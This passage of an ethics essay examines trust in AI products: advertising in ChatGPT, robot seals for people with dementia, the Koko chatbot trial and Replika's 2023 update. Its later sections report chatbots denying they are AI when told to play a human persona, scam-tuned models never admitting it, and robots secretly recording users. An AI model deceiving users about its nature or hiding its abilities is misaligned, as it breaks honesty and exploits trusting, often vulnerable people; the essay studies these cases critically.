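She may be less happy about how the company chose the card. If she had been talking about her son's debts and saw an ad for loans, she might feel that the company had used something she said in confidence, even though no lender saw her words. Whether it had breached her trust would depend on what it told her beforehand and how easily she could say no. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI will ask some users before it personalises their ads, which is better than making them find a setting. But OpenAI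 still uses the current chat to choose ads, and a Free user who objects has to opt out of ads altogether and accept fewer messages.

Sponsored Agents are harder to defend. Joan would know which firm was behind one when she clicked on it, and she could expect it to favour that firm. But more than half of the people whom Salvi and colleagues warned still chose a sponsored book. If the agent sounds like the assistant she confides in every night, she may trust it in the same way, despite the label at the top of the window.

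Paid influence within the answer is a breach of trust in almost every form. Joan asked for a judgment about what would be good for her, and the developer sold part of that judgment to someone else. The influence also fails Baier's test, because she would read the answer differently if she knew about the payment. She would have this complaint even if agent B sold her house at a good price. A label would remove the complaint only if it made clear that payment had affected the whole comparison, and such a label would leave her little reason to ask the assistant. OpenAI says it does not sell such influence. If it did, it would break an explicit promise and possibly consumer law on deception.

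A developer could also shape its assistant's answers to keep advertisers in general, without any advertiser paying for a particular answer. Suppose Joan asks whether she needs a new washing machine, when she only needs to clean the filter. Telling her so would not lead to a sale. When choosing between two versions of its model that users like equally, the developer might pick one because it leads to more purchases from ads. If it does this with every update, the assistant will gradually become more likely to recommend a new washing machine to people like Joan.

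There would be no ad to label, because nobody paid for the answer. The developer could even say that ads do not influence answers, if it meant only that no ad enters the system that writes them. This would still be a breach of trust if the developer did it knowingly, for the same reason that knowingly keeping flattery would be.

There is no evidence that OpenAI chooses its models this way, and doing so would break its promise to optimise answers for helpfulness. Outsiders would find it hard to check. Comparing the answers that free and paying users get would not reveal a slant if both groups use the same model, because both would get the same slant.

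### Free access and its price

OpenAI's main argument for ads, made in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), is that they help pay for a free service with more than a billion weekly users. This is a serious argument, since Joan, whose family is in debt, may well prefer an ad for estate agents to a monthly fee. Subscriptions don't remove the conflict of interest, since companion apps that sell them also press people to stay. OpenAI has said it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent, according to Campaign Asia's *OpenAI announces plans for ads in ChatGPT*.

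The security expert Bruce Schneier and a data scientist argued against advertising in AI assistants in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, published on Schneier on Security shortly before the ads began. They recall that Altman once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling". They expect AI companies to profit from manipulating users on behalf of advertisers and investors, and cite Google as their main evidence. Google typically gets 80 to 90 per cent of its revenue from advertising, and they argue that after two decades of this its search engine serves the company's needs more than its users'. A chatbot could influence users more than a page of links can, because it can respond to each person's doubts. They want governments to require disclosure of paid endorsements, give people control over their data, and invest in publicly run AI models.

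Some of their evidence is weaker than their conclusion. The reviews they cite found AI about as persuasive as people, not irresistible, though having a good salesperson in every conversation would still be a large change. OpenAI also says it has so far kept ads out of ChatGPT's answers.

The warning about incentives is harder to dismiss. At the end of August, OpenAI's ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, or less than a dollar per weekly user. To reach $100 billion, the company would need about $83 from each of its current 1.2 billion users. More cards and advertisers could supply some of that. But if sponsored advice sells as well as it did in the book experiment, keeping ads out of the answers will cost OpenAI more as its targets rise.

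## Care robots and what their users understand

Joan knows that her assistant is a program, though she is wrong about other things. Her older sister Ruth has dementia and lives in a care home, where a carer puts a white robot seal on the lounge table three afternoons a week. The seal moves and squeaks when someone strokes it. Ruth thinks it is alive and asks whether anyone has fed it. Nobody told her it was an animal, but nobody has corrected her. The staff say she is calmer after spending time with it.

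Most people in the earlier cases could in principle find out what a company was doing and object to it. Ruth probably can't, however clearly the manufacturer explains itself. So it is unclear whether she can trust the seal at all, and what the people who gave it to her owe her.

### The devices and the evidence for them

Ruth's seal is a Paro, which *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people* calls the best-researched robot pet. *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* says that most Australian care homes don't let residents keep pets, and that robots can stand in for the animals. In *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) cite a *New Yorker* report that departments for the ageing in 21 US states have given out more than 20,000 cheaper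 robot pets. Other devices hold conversations, including ElliQ, which is openly presented as technology, as The Ethics Centre's *Can robots solve our aged care crisis* points out.

One of the more encouraging trials involved 85 people with dementia in six Japanese group homes. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* reports that the researchers randomly assigned each home to use Paro once or three times a week for a month, and that residents used it without help from health professionals. *An RCT assessing the effects of varying exposure times* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2025), which seems to be an earlier report of the same trial, adds that each session lasted an hour, with the seal on a table in a shared room.

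The clearest benefit was to the care staff, whose burden score fell by 3.29 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26) in the homes with three sessions a week. The severity of residents' symptoms, such as agitation, fell by 1.98 points, but that result was not statistically significant. Every home had a Paro, so the trial compared more use of the seal with less, and can't show whether a soft toy or an hour with a visitor would have worked as well.

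Other trials have had mixed results. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled four Paro studies with 484 participants and found a small to moderate reduction in agitation that just missed statistical significance. The largest of the four found no significant difference from usual care. Paro may well calm Ruth, but the benefits used to defend her mistake may not be large.

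### Three misunderstandings

In *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* (2024), Palmier, Rigaud and colleagues review 25 publications on robots and similar devices that coach older people. They cite Elena Portacolone and her colleagues, who list three ways such devices can mislead people with dementia.

A user may be wrong about who is behind the device. She may think a doctor reads what she types to a medical chatbot, or not realise that a person sometimes guides the robot remotely. She may also believe that the robot's feelings are real. Some older people worry that their robot will forget them while they are away from home. A user may also, like Ruth, be wrong about what kind of thing the device is.

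People can make one of these mistakes without the others. Ruth could learn that the seal is a machine and still believe it is fond of her. Joan knows what her assistant is and may not believe it cares about her, but she has little idea what the company behind it is trying to achieve.

A robot that spoke in a relative's voice would make all three mistakes more likely. In interviews for *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, older people, relatives and carers objected to giving Pepper, a humanoid robot, such a voice. "If it's the son, then it's the son," one older person said.

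It isn't always clear that the user of a robot pet is mistaken about what it is. *Sociology of emotion and affect* summarises a study by Persson and colleagues of five Swedish dementia homes. Guidelines there require staff to introduce a robot as a robot, but the carers watched how each resident reacted and let the residents decide for themselves what it was. Some thought the pet was real and some thought it was fake. Others seemed to leave the question open and cuddled it anyway, much as children play with dolls. Occasionally, residents became angry because they felt that the staff had manipulated them into playing with a fake animal.

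### Whether comfort justifies the pretence

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, and Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, think it is wrong to offer people like Ruth this kind of comfort. *In the hands of machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) starts from the claim that robots can't care about anyone, so people who feel loved by a robot are usually mistaken. But most people want to be loved, not merely to believe they are. The Sparrows compare this with Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people convincing experiences of a better life. Most of us would refuse to live in it, because we want our lives to actually go well. If so, happiness that depends on a mistake about the robot doesn't make someone's life better. The Sparrows count such happiness as a harm, and think anyone who sets out to produce it treats people as objects to manipulate, however kind the motive.

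They also hold that people have a duty to see the world as it is. In an earlier paper, *The march of the robot dogs*, Robert Sparrow wrote that robot pets require "sentimentality of a morally deplorable sort". That seems too hard on Ruth, who can't be at fault for missing what her illness prevents her from seeing. The argument about what people want is stronger, because it doesn't blame her. If she wants a living creature to know her and be glad of her company, the seal doesn't give her that.

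One reply is that the comfort doesn't always depend on a mistake. *Emerging Technologies and Vulnerabilities in Older Adults Without Cognitive Impairments* quotes someone who liked Paro because "you don't have to feed him or clean his litter box". The Swedish residents who left the question open seem to have enjoyed their robots too. The Sparrows accept that robots can give this sort of pleasure, but they compare it to having an interesting view from the window and doubt that it does much lasting good.

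In *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2017) compares machines that create illusions to stage magic. The comparison helps explain why an illusion need not wrong anyone, since a magician's audience has come to see tricks. Ruth, however, did not choose to see an illusion, so the comparison fits her less well than it fits a resident who half-knows what the seal is and plays along.

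Human carers also mislead people with dementia, sometimes on professional advice, to spare them distress. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) points out that a robot that fully imitated a human carer would therefore sometimes deceive people too. The care staff in *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* went along with residents who talked about the robots as real animals, and worried more about the residents' wellbeing than about deception. But a doctor interviewed for *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* felt that using the robots meant deceiving people, and disliked it.

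Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics* that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intends it to, and that the deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society. On this view, Ruth's false belief is fairly harmless while she strokes the seal for an hour and then forgets it, but it would be harmful if she lay awake worrying that the seal was hungry or saved her lunch for it.

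It would also be harmful if the home used her contentment as a reason to send fewer people to sit with her. This is the Sparrows' more practical worry, and I think their better one. They report that wages made up 75 to 80 per cent of operating costs in Australian homes for people with high care needs, and that cleaners provide much of the human contact some residents get. A robot that saves staff time may therefore leave residents with less company. The Sparrows want well-informed older people to decide whether care robots are acceptable by comparing them with realistic alternatives, such as shorter visits from human carers, rather than with no care at all.

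### Feigned feelings and hidden abilities

In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher argues that critics of robots with fake feelings are worrying about the wrong thing. He calls a robot's signal deceptive if it violates the expectations people normally attach to such signals and serves some further purpose, whether the robot's own or someone else's, such as its designer's. He sorts deceptions by what they are about. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot, as when a medical robot exaggerates a patient's illness to sell treatment. In superficial state deception, the robot seems to have a feeling or ability it lacks, while in hidden state deception it conceals an ability it has.

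Danaher thinks a robot that shows feelings is usually not deceiving anyone. Nobody can look directly into another person's mind, so his partner can judge whether he loves her only by what he says and does. If that is good enough evidence between people, he sees no reason to reject it when it comes from a robot. He claims only that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has when deciding how to treat others, not that it is all there is to love. In his view, facts about brains and living tissue don't override this evidence, since we would not start ignoring the feelings of someone who behaved like an ordinary adult but turned out to have no brain. A robot can still mislead people if its behaviour is inconsistent, for instance if it is affectionate one day and acts against its user's interests the next. Painted eyes are also poor evidence that a robot can see, but the remedy is to look at more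 of its behaviour.

This argument is less convincing for a product than for a person or a dog. A dog's whimper is good evidence of pain partly because nobody designed it to make the owner feel needed. The people who designed the seal's squeak wanted users to become fond of the seal, so the squeak may be better evidence of their aims than of anything the seal feels. Danaher recognises this problem and compares it to the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane falls in love with one man because of letters another man wrote for him. He says we should always ask whose motives a robot's signals serve.

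Hiding an ability is different, as in Danaher's example of a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording her. Palmier and colleagues give an example closer to Ruth's case. An older person may put an animal-shaped robot to sleep because she has had enough of it, without knowing that it can still record her.

Danaher borrows a distinction from the philosopher Avishai Margalit to explain why this is a betrayal. Thin relations, such as a sale, have a limited purpose and come with few duties. Thick relations, such as family and friendship, rest on a shared history and a sense of belonging, and they require loyalty. Margalit describes betrayal as ungluing a thick relation by giving someone good reason to reconsider what it meant. It typically involves a third party, as an affair does. Danaher thinks that people can form thick relations with robots, especially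 robots that companies sell as friends or carers. If such a robot secretly collects information for someone else against its user's interests, the user has good reason to reconsider what their relationship meant.

Danaher thinks a robot that shows affection doesn't by itself give its user any such reason. He also thinks his two claims depend on each other. If all affection from robots were fake, there would be no real relationship to betray, and secret recording by a companion robot would be no worse than any other spying.

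That last step seems unnecessary. Ruth holds the seal in her lap and talks to it because she finds it comforting. If a company used that closeness to collect what she says, that would be a breach of trust even if the seal feels nothing and their friendship is one-sided. This view also makes it easier to identify the betrayer. Danaher says the thick relation exists between the robot and its user, and he places the manufacturer outside it, but people at the company decided to put in the microphone.

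### How people judge robot deceptions

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested whether other people draw Danaher's distinctions. They recruited 507 people online, gave each one of three short stories, and analysed the answers of the 498 who passed screening. In one story, a care robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, that her husband will be home soon, although he died three years earlier. In another, a cleaning robot secretly films a guest in a rented house. In the third, a robot working in a shop complains that it will be sore after carrying a couch, and a worried colleague tells it to stop.

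| What the robot did | Average approval (−100 to +100) | Average deceptiveness (0–100) | Called it deceptive | Said someone besides the robot was deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lied to Maria about her husband | +22.7 | 62.4 | 55% | 21% |
| Secretly filmed a guest | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% | 80% |
| Complained of soreness it couldn't feel | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% | 25% |

People judged the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the fake soreness, but on average they approved of the lie. Many said it prevented harm or spared her feelings. Like the care staff, they seem to have cared more about the purpose of an act than about whether it was deceptive.

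The results support Danaher's claim that hiding an ability is the most serious of these deceptions. They give less support to his defence of displays of feeling, since most people disapproved of the sore robot. He could answer that this robot was inconsistent, because nothing else about it suggested that it had muscles. The stories also differed in more than the type of deception. People would object to secret filming in a bedroom even if the owner had used an ordinary camera, so we can't tell how much of the disapproval came from the robot's disguise. None of the participants interacted with an actual robot.

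The last column suggests that people look to the humans behind a robot when it spies on them. Of the 161 people who read about the filming, 111 said the owner or manager of the house was being deceptive, while only 16 mentioned the robot's programmer or maker.

### The character, the product and the organisation

*Trusting social robots* (Sweeney, 2022) explains how someone can be fond of a robot without being fooled by it. Sweeney thinks a social robot is both a manufactured product and a fictional character that the user creates in response to how it looks and behaves. She calls her imaginary Paro Snowy. Snowy is affectionate and seems to care about her health, though Sweeney knows that the Paro has no feelings. She can enjoy Snowy's company and then remind herself that Snowy is a fiction.

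With people, friendly behaviour is usually a fair guide to friendly intentions, and human trust would break down if it weren't. Sweeney can't infer friendly intentions from Snowy's behaviour. The manufacturer could change the Paro's software to record her conversations, then sell them to a marketing company, and Snowy would be as affectionate as before. To trust Snowy, she needs to judge separately that the product does what its maker advertises and doesn't secretly do other things. If she reads in a newspaper that Paros record their owners, she should stop trusting Snowy, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

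Sweeney describes this as a judgment of the product's reliability, but it involves more than reliance. A Paro that recorded every word without fault would be reliable at recording, but she would object because the maker had sold it as a companion and so committed itself to something else. Her judgment of the product is therefore partly a judgment of the company, including whether it will keep its commitments after the next update. She asks manufacturers to be open about everything their robots can do, since owners can't find out by playing with them.

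An older person often gets a robot from a care home rather than from its maker. Cameron, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Triad Model*, argue that researchers have focused too much on the user and the robot and left out the "deployer", the person or organisation that the user sees as responsible for the robot. In their model, trust in the robot depends partly on trust in the deployer, which in a care home would usually be the home itself. If the home also chooses the robot's settings and decides when to take the robot away, it has part of the control that makes someone a developer.

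Their main evidence comes from three attempts to run the same experiment with the same robot arm, which people guided to pull bolts out of tubes. University volunteers saw little risk in taking part. Workers at a manufacturing firm feared that their employer would use poor results to choose whom to dismiss. They agreed to take part after the researchers held workshops with them and promised not to show the firm anyone's individual results. At a unionised aerospace firm already in a dispute over automation, workers distrusted the management so much that the experiment never started.

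Cameron and colleagues also asked eleven young adults to build Lego models of robots giving care. The participants first imagined robots that would keep secrets better than people do. When the researchers asked them to turn their stories around, one participant realised that a manager might exploit what the robot knew about the staff. The group was small, and Cameron and colleagues say nobody has yet formally tested the model. But the model fits the survey, in which most people focused on the owner of the house rather than the cleaning robot.

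### Trusting on someone else's behalf

Ruth can't make the judgment that Sweeney recommends, because she sees only the animal and not the product. Sweeney discusses a similar case from the philosopher Jonathan Tallant, about a five-year-old called Wiley whose sister has tricked him into thinking that his blackboard is communicating with him. Tallant says that Wiley trusts the blackboard as a result, but shouldn't. Sweeney replies that robot owners are unlike Wiley because they have willingly gone along with a pretence. Ruth has not, so in this respect she is more like Wiley.

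Ruth can still be betrayed. She may trust the carer who brings the seal, and as Baier points out, people can trust without noticing it. If the seal recorded her and the carer knew, the carer would have failed her, whatever Ruth believed about the seal.

Joan can make part of the judgment for Ruth. She can ask the home who made the seal, whether it has a microphone and who receives the data. If the answers satisfy her, she trusts the home and the company with her sister's care. But if Joan is wrong, Ruth will suffer. Kropf (2025), in *Trust as a Solution to Human Vulnerability*, suggests that trusting a care robot can make people less vulnerable, because someone who lets it help her out of bed can do more than she could alone. He stresses that this depends on the person's own willingness to trust, for good reasons. Joan can't supply that willingness for Ruth. She can give permission, and the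 company can betray her by lying to her, but she can't make Ruth's trust any better informed.

Her permission should reflect what Ruth would have wanted. Palmier and colleagues report recommendations that people state their wishes while they still can, or name someone to decide for them. Berridge and colleagues asked 825 American adults to imagine having dementia and say how they would feel if a carer let them believe that an artificial companion was a real human. About 69 per cent said they would be uncomfortable, and people over 64 were more likely to say so. Nearly all the participants were white, and the question was about a supposed human, so the survey doesn't show how many people would mind being allowed to believe that a robot seal was real. But it gives relatives a reason to ask early rather than assume that a comforting mistake is welcome.

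Relatives and carers also have their own interests. In the Japanese trial, the measurable benefit was a lighter burden on staff. A home may save money if Ruth needs less attention, and Joan may feel less guilty about visiting once a month if she hears that her sister is happy with the seal. These interests can affect their decisions even if they act in good faith. Someone with nothing to gain, such as an independent advocate, could check whether Ruth still sees as many people as she did before the seal arrived.

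Even a conscientious relative can't inspect the software. The developer therefore owes Joan and the home the explanation that it can't usefully give Ruth, and a new one whenever an update changes what the seal can do. *Introducing Artificial Companions to Users with Dementia in Unregulated Markets* (Portacolone, Halpern and colleagues, 2019) warns that companies have put such products on sale faster than regulators have adapted. In the meantime, one could apply Baier's test to Joan instead of Ruth. If she would take the seal away after learning everything the company knows about it, the company is relying on her ignorance, and her permission counts for very little.

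The same test is harder to apply to Ruth. If someone tells her that the seal is a machine, its effect on her might change, or she might forget by the next afternoon. Some of the Swedish residents kept cuddling their robots without caring much what they were, while others were furious. The carer in the lounge can see which way Ruth reacts better than Joan can. Palmier and colleagues recommend watching a user's behaviour for signs of reluctance, and cite the view that the final decision belongs to the user. If Ruth pushes the seal away, the carer should put it back in the cupboard, even if Joan has signed the form.

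## Emotional support written by a machine: the Koko trial

Ruth may never understand what the seal is, but most people who use an online support service could easily understand who is answering them if told. Suppose Joan comes home from a bad visit to her sister and posts about it on such a service. A stranger replies that he has had visits like that too, and she feels a little better. Later she learns that a language model wrote the reply and the stranger only pressed "send".

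In January 2023 the co-founder of a real service, Koko, announced that it had tried something close to this.

### What Koko did

Koko is a free service whose users support each other anonymously. Someone describes a problem, Koko's chatbot passes the description to another user, and that user writes back. On the messaging platform Discord, Koko promised to connect people with "real people who truly get you", as Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) reported.

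In October 2022 Koko began letting helpers use GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to draft their replies. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, the helper could edit, send or reject the draft. The test covered about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages, and Koko ended it after a few days.

Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, described the results on Twitter. Users had rated the machine-assisted messages significantly higher than the ones people wrote alone, and response times had halved to under a minute. But he wrote that the approach stopped working "once people learned" that a machine had helped write the messages, and that simulated empathy "feels weird, empty."

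Many readers took this to mean that Koko had hidden the machine's role from people in distress and told them afterwards. Morris replied that the "people" who learned were himself and his team. He said that Koko had explained the bot to users when they signed up, and that each assisted message carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". New Scientist updated its 2023 article, *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot*, to include his account.

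If Morris is right, the trial shows much less than his first posts suggested, because the remark about simulated empathy describes the founders' reaction to formulaic prose, not what happened when users found out. The high ratings are also hard to interpret, because outsiders can't tell how many users read the note. Morris told Vice that users could choose whether to read it, and he had no plan to publish the study.

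They may not have learned much from the note anyway. Koko's chatbot already introduced users to the service and carried every message between them. Someone used to it could easily have thought "in collaboration with Koko Bot" meant the bot had delivered the reply or prompted the helper, as it always did.

Morris also argued that the trial was exempt from the usual rules on informed consent, because Koko collected no personal information and users consent when they join. No ethics board reviewed the trial, and Gizmodo points out that a private company working outside formal medicine doesn't need such a review. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told Gizmodo that anyone who goes beyond standard care should "overly disclose" what they are doing. According to Koko's website, at least two million people had used the service, most of them adolescents.

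Morris's defence is stronger against the charge of lying than against the charge of breach of trust. People who join a service that promises "real people" have agreed to hear from strangers, but it is much less clear that they have agreed to help test whether a program can stand in for those strangers.

### The same words under two labels

Koko had run a better test of this question in January 2018, described in *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* (Morris, Kouddous et al., 2018). Koko gave 1,284 new users replies that other users had written, but told about a third of the recipients that a robot was the author. The supposed robot introduced its reply with "I'm just a robot and I'm still learning", which may have lowered its ratings further.

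Researchers have since run larger experiments of this kind. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, had people describe their own emotional experiences and gave them AI-written replies labelled as written by a human or by an AI. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a similar experiment with medical advice. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to judge relationship advice meant for somebody else.

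| Experiment | People | What they read | Human label compared with AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 1,284 | Another user's reply to their own post | 61% rated it good, against 52% |
| Rubin and colleagues | 6,282 in nine studies | AI-written replies to their own experiences | More empathic and supportive |
| *Influence of believed AI involvement* | 1,050 | Medical advice | More empathic, by 0.27 standard deviations |
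| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | 641 | Advice for someone else | No significant difference |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | 500 | Advice for someone else | Quality 3.9 out of 5, against 3.6 |

The label seems to have a modest effect on ratings. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* reports a gap of 0.34 standard deviations in one of Rubin's studies. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the human label would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60 per cent of the time.

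The wording can matter more than the label. In the second experiment by Festor and colleagues, advice written by GPT-4 scored 0.59 points higher for quality than advice written by people, regardless of how it was labelled. This difference was nearly twice the effect of the label. But the participants didn't need comfort themselves, and the researchers had picked the texts that seemed most human. Their first experiment may also have missed an effect, because they had to exclude 288 of its 931 participants, who couldn't correctly recall their instructions.

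People may want a human reply even if they would rate a machine's more highly. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) had people choose repeatedly between human and AI replies that were truthfully labelled. In the first three studies, participants chose the human 57 to 62 per cent of the time, yet rated the AI's replies higher. The gap in ratings was almost one point on a seven-point scale when student assistants had written the human replies. It shrank to about a fifth of a point when the human replies came from trained crisis responders and other people selected for their skill.

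The value of comfort depends partly on who people think it comes from. Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. That makes sense, because a clear account of why Joan feels guilty about her sister could help her whoever wrote it. But "I've been there too" is a claim about the writer, and it is false if a program wrote it and the helper has never been there. Koko had run into this problem in 2016, when its bot presented users' old replies as its own. Some were personal stories, including one about an eating disorder.

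Other benefits depend less on the source. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people benefited from talking about their feelings for 25 minutes, whether they believed they were talking to a person or an AI. Putting a problem into words may help regardless of who reads them.

Koko's defenders could add that a helper may care about someone but not know what to say. The review *Human 2.0?* describes a randomised trial in which AI suggestions helped people write more empathic replies, especially those who had struggled at first. A helper who reads Joan's post, feels for her and borrows some phrases is like someone who buys a card with a printed verse. Joan would probably not mind, since everyone knows that the sender of a card didn't write the verse. But a helper who sends the draft without reading her post hasn't given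 her the attention she thinks she received, and Koko's note would have been the same in both cases.

Even an honest label may not help a careful helper who uses AI much. In the medical experiment, people rated advice from "human + AI" no more empathic than advice from AI alone. Rubin and colleagues found that people felt less supported by a supposedly human reply when they suspected AI had helped with it. Services that use machine drafts without saying so may therefore harm helpers who write every word themselves. Anat Perry, one of the researchers, warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that messages may stop seeming sincere once people assume AI writes all of them.

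### Attachment among people who know

People who know they are talking to a machine may still not keep their distance, although these experiments might suggest they would. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, which *Conversational Agents in the Treatment of Mental Health Problems* calls the first program of its kind. It imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning what people typed into questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it and knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

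Today's users of companion chatbots also know that a company programmed their chatbot but still believe it has intentions, according to *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026). Replika users both comfort their companions and receive comfort from them, and they worry about how their companions are doing.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a randomised study that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. The relationship-seeking versions made people more attached, measured mainly by how sad they felt each week when the conversations ended. Attachment grew even as people found the AI less appealing, and it was strongest when the AI sought a relationship only moderately. The researchers note that novelty fades in healthy human relationships too, so growing attachment isn't a bad sign by itself.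 But the results mean that a developer can adjust how attached users become.

These findings don't really contradict the label experiments, which mostly measured reactions to a single reply, whereas attachment builds up over many conversations. Joan may be less moved by a reply because a machine wrote it and still miss the machine when it is gone.

### Whether reminders work

Some laws now require chatbots to tell users that they are AI, and some require them to repeat the notice. Good evidence on whether this helps comes from research on political chatbots rather than companion chatbots. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no notice. A second saw a card saying the content was AI-generated and a banner that stayed up throughout the chat. A third saw both, plus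 the chatbot's actual instructions, which included persuading the user and concealing that aim.

People with no notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and people with the banner moved 13.1. The banner didn't make them feel less warmly towards the chatbot either. Nearly 98 per cent of them remembered the banner afterwards, but they learned almost nothing new from it, because at least 98 per cent of every group, including those who saw no notice, knew they had been talking to an AI. Those who read the instructions moved only 6.3 points.

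The conversations were short, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even the fuller notice might lose its effect as people get used to it. Still, the result fits what we know about companion users, who rarely mistake a chatbot for a person. A reminder every few hours would probably do little to weaken their attachment.

Repeated reminders that a companion is an AI might even hurt lonely users. If an AI label makes kind words less comforting, these users could lose some of the comfort while staying just as attached. This is an inference from studies of single replies, and reminders may help the few users who do forget they are talking to a machine. The inference gives some support to the gentler approach of *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, which recommends that companions for teenagers be warm but honest about not being human, and never imply that they have needs the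 user must meet.

In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) prefer that a chatbot say it is an AI whenever someone asks. They note that Character.AI displays "This is A.I." in small type, that people stop noticing such labels, and that a phone call can't display one. Under their proposal, a chatbot could still play a role. It could answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", a question about the role, but would have to answer no to "Are you a human?"

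### Chatbots that claim to be human

Many chatbots do not reliably admit to being an AI when asked. Gausen and colleagues put twenty versions of the question to six text models, and one chatbot answered, "No, I'm Marcus—just a regular guy." When the standing instructions described a helpful assistant, most of the models almost always admitted to being an AI. When the instructions told them to be a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most admitted it less than 50 per cent of the time. When the instructions forbade them to say they were AI, the rate fell below 1.5 per cent.

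*RealityTest* (2026), a larger test from the same institute, the UK's AI Security Institute, used questions from real people. Its 784 participants in 49 countries wrote or spoke what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31 per cent of their messages were direct questions. Others included questions like "Are you married?" or suggestions of a video call. The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent or a companion, with instructions that didn't mention disclosure. The share of answers that disclosed being an AI ranged from 8 per cent for the worst model to 92 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the wording of the question made more difference than the choice of model. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed it nearly 90 per cent of the time with no role to play, but less than 5 per cent of the time after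 a one-sentence instruction not to.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested three commercial models that were instructed to keep up a human persona. When asked whether they were AI, none of them admitted it in 300 attempts. Newer models may do better.

Two parties are usually responsible for a lie of this kind. The business or scammer that deploys the chatbot writes the instruction, and the developer supplies a model that will obey it. The developer can't know about every deployment, but it can train the model to refuse this instruction. Gausen and colleagues added a line telling the models always to disclose, but found that a contrary instruction still kept the disclosure rate below 25 per cent, so training would have to do more than that line did.

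### What a user has to understand

Someone writing to Koko first needs to know that a machine took part in the reply, because otherwise she can't tell whether anyone read her post. She would have learned more from "A program drafted this and a person approved it" than from the name of a familiar bot. Joan already knows her assistant is a machine, so hearing it again would do little for her.

A user also needs to know what the system can do. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) describes how Character.AI users create "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters. A person can be sure that such a character is software and still assume that somebody has tested it for the job, or that it will alert somebody if she says she wants to die.

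A user needs to know who controls the system, so that she knows who can change it and who must answer for it. At Koko this was unclear, because OpenAI had trained the model, Koko offered the draft, and the helper pressed "send". In comments to Vice, the linguist Emily Bender asked whether Koko was pushing all accountability for harmful suggestions onto the helpers who chose to use the system.

Finally, Joan needs to know what that party gains. The political chatbot experiment suggests that knowing this may protect people better than knowing they are talking to a machine, though the experiment disclosed the chatbot's aim and methods rather than anyone's profits. It would help Joan to know that the company earns more the longer she talks.

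Joan doesn't need to understand how a language model works for any of this. As a rough guide, Baier's test implies that the company should also tell her anything that would make her stop relying on the system as she does now. But the facts make her trust well placed only if they show that the system and the company deserve it. People who had read the political chatbot's instructions still shifted six points toward its position. If the company tells Joan everything but continues to tune the replies to keep her up, she may still be awake at 11:20 even though she understands exactly what it is doing.

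## Companions changed, withdrawn or sold: Replika, GPT-4o and Character.AI

A user can understand exactly what her assistant is and still find a different one on her phone the next day. Replika's maker changed its companions in 2023 without notice. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2026, and by the end of that year the bankrupt company behind Character.AI was selling the app along with its users' chats.

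Many users grieved over these changes. Whether a company wronged them depends more on what it had led them to expect than on their grief, since people also grieve when a good neighbour moves away.

### Replika's update of February 2023

Luka, the company behind Replika, advertised it as "The AI companion who cares: Always here to listen and talk." Subscribers could make their companion a partner or a spouse, and those who chose a spouse were invited to exchange vows. A subscription also included erotic role-play, in which the companion flirted and exchanged sexual messages with the user. Subscribers could pay monthly, yearly, or $299.99 once for lifetime access.

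On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, which fined Luka two years later, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content through the app. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning them. Companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why their companions had changed or how long it would last, and moderators of the Replika forums on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

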